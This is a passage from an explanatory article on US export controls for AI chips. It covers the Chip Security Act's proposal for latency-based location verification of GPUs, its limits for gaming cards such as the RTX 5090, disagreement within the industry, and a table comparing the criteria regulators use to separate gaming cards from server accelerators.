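The Chip Security Act would allow several kinds of mechanism, including inspections of data centers, statements by companies and signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the bill became law to introduce the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that this is too slow. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who expects inspectors can move the evidence.

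Inspections and company statements make sense for data centers but not for people's homes. For gaming cards, signals are the only practical option. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through glass fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

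distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometers from Frankfurt, would need at least 88 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so faking a nearby location would require stealing the chip's key.

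The method is less exact for gaming cards. A home connection can easily add 10 milliseconds, which increases the possible distance by 1,000 kilometers. The method can still distinguish Germany from China, but not Taipei from Fuzhou, a Chinese city about 250 kilometers away. Gamers also switch their computers off, so a missing response would prove little.

The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

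Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a data-center chip's location from communication delays. The software used a security feature called confidential computing, which Nvidia offers on accelerators but not on GeForce cards. Gaming cards would probably need new hardware or a less secure version of the software that smugglers could defeat more easily.

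Location tracking would help most with the smuggled RTX 5090s that are now hard to trace. If Nvidia built tracking into every card, it could also detect those that smugglers buy in American shops. But it would do nothing about exempt cards, which can legally be shipped to China, and it can't show whether a card is running a game or training a model. It would also give Beijing another reason to suspect back doors in American chips.

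### The criteria compared

The table covers the same questions for every criterion. The RTX 4090 and the L40S server card are a useful test case because they use the same die.

| Criterion | Separates the RTX 4090 from the L40S? | Would wrongly catch | Would miss | Who has to check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Only with a limit between 5,285 and 5,864 | The fastest gaming cards | Large groups of slower cards | Exporter | In force |
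| Performance density | Only with a limit between about 8.7 and 9.6 | Mainstream gaming cards, if there were no exemption | Older or very large chips | Exporter | In force, with the consumer exemption |
| "Designed or marketed" test | Yes | Some professional cards | Gaming and workstation cards that buyers put in servers | Exporter, and BIS if there is a notification | In force |
| Interconnect speed | No | Future gaming cards with faster PCI Express | Server cards without fast links | Exporter | Dropped in October 2023 |
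| Memory bandwidth | No | The RTX 5090, if the limit is low | Server cards with GDDR | Exporter | Used in reviewing licenses for China |
| HBM | No | Almost no gaming cards | Accelerators with other memory | Exporter or foundry | Not a basis for exempting chips |
| Built-in limit on communication | Yes, if only gaming cards have it | Some video editing and engineering | Running finished models | Chipmaker and BIS | Proposal |
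| Periodic authorization | Only if the licensing office treats them differently | Owners who can't renew their license | Cards already sold | Chipmaker or regulator | Proposal |
| Allowance per buyer | No, it counts quantity | Distributors and internet cafés | Front companies and used cards | Exporters and BIS | Rescinded without enforcement |
| Registration of clusters | No, it counts quantity | Large groups of gaming PCs, if the threshold is low | Hidden clusters | Operators and inspectors | US reporting order revoked; treaties only proposed |
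| Remote-access rule | No, it covers both | Game streaming and film rendering for Chinese companies | Exempt cards and smaller amounts | Exporters and data centers | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Location verification | No | Gamers outside China who buy an RTX 5090 | Exempt cards and misuse in permitted countries | Chipmaker, exporters and the Commerce Department | Bill pending in Congress |
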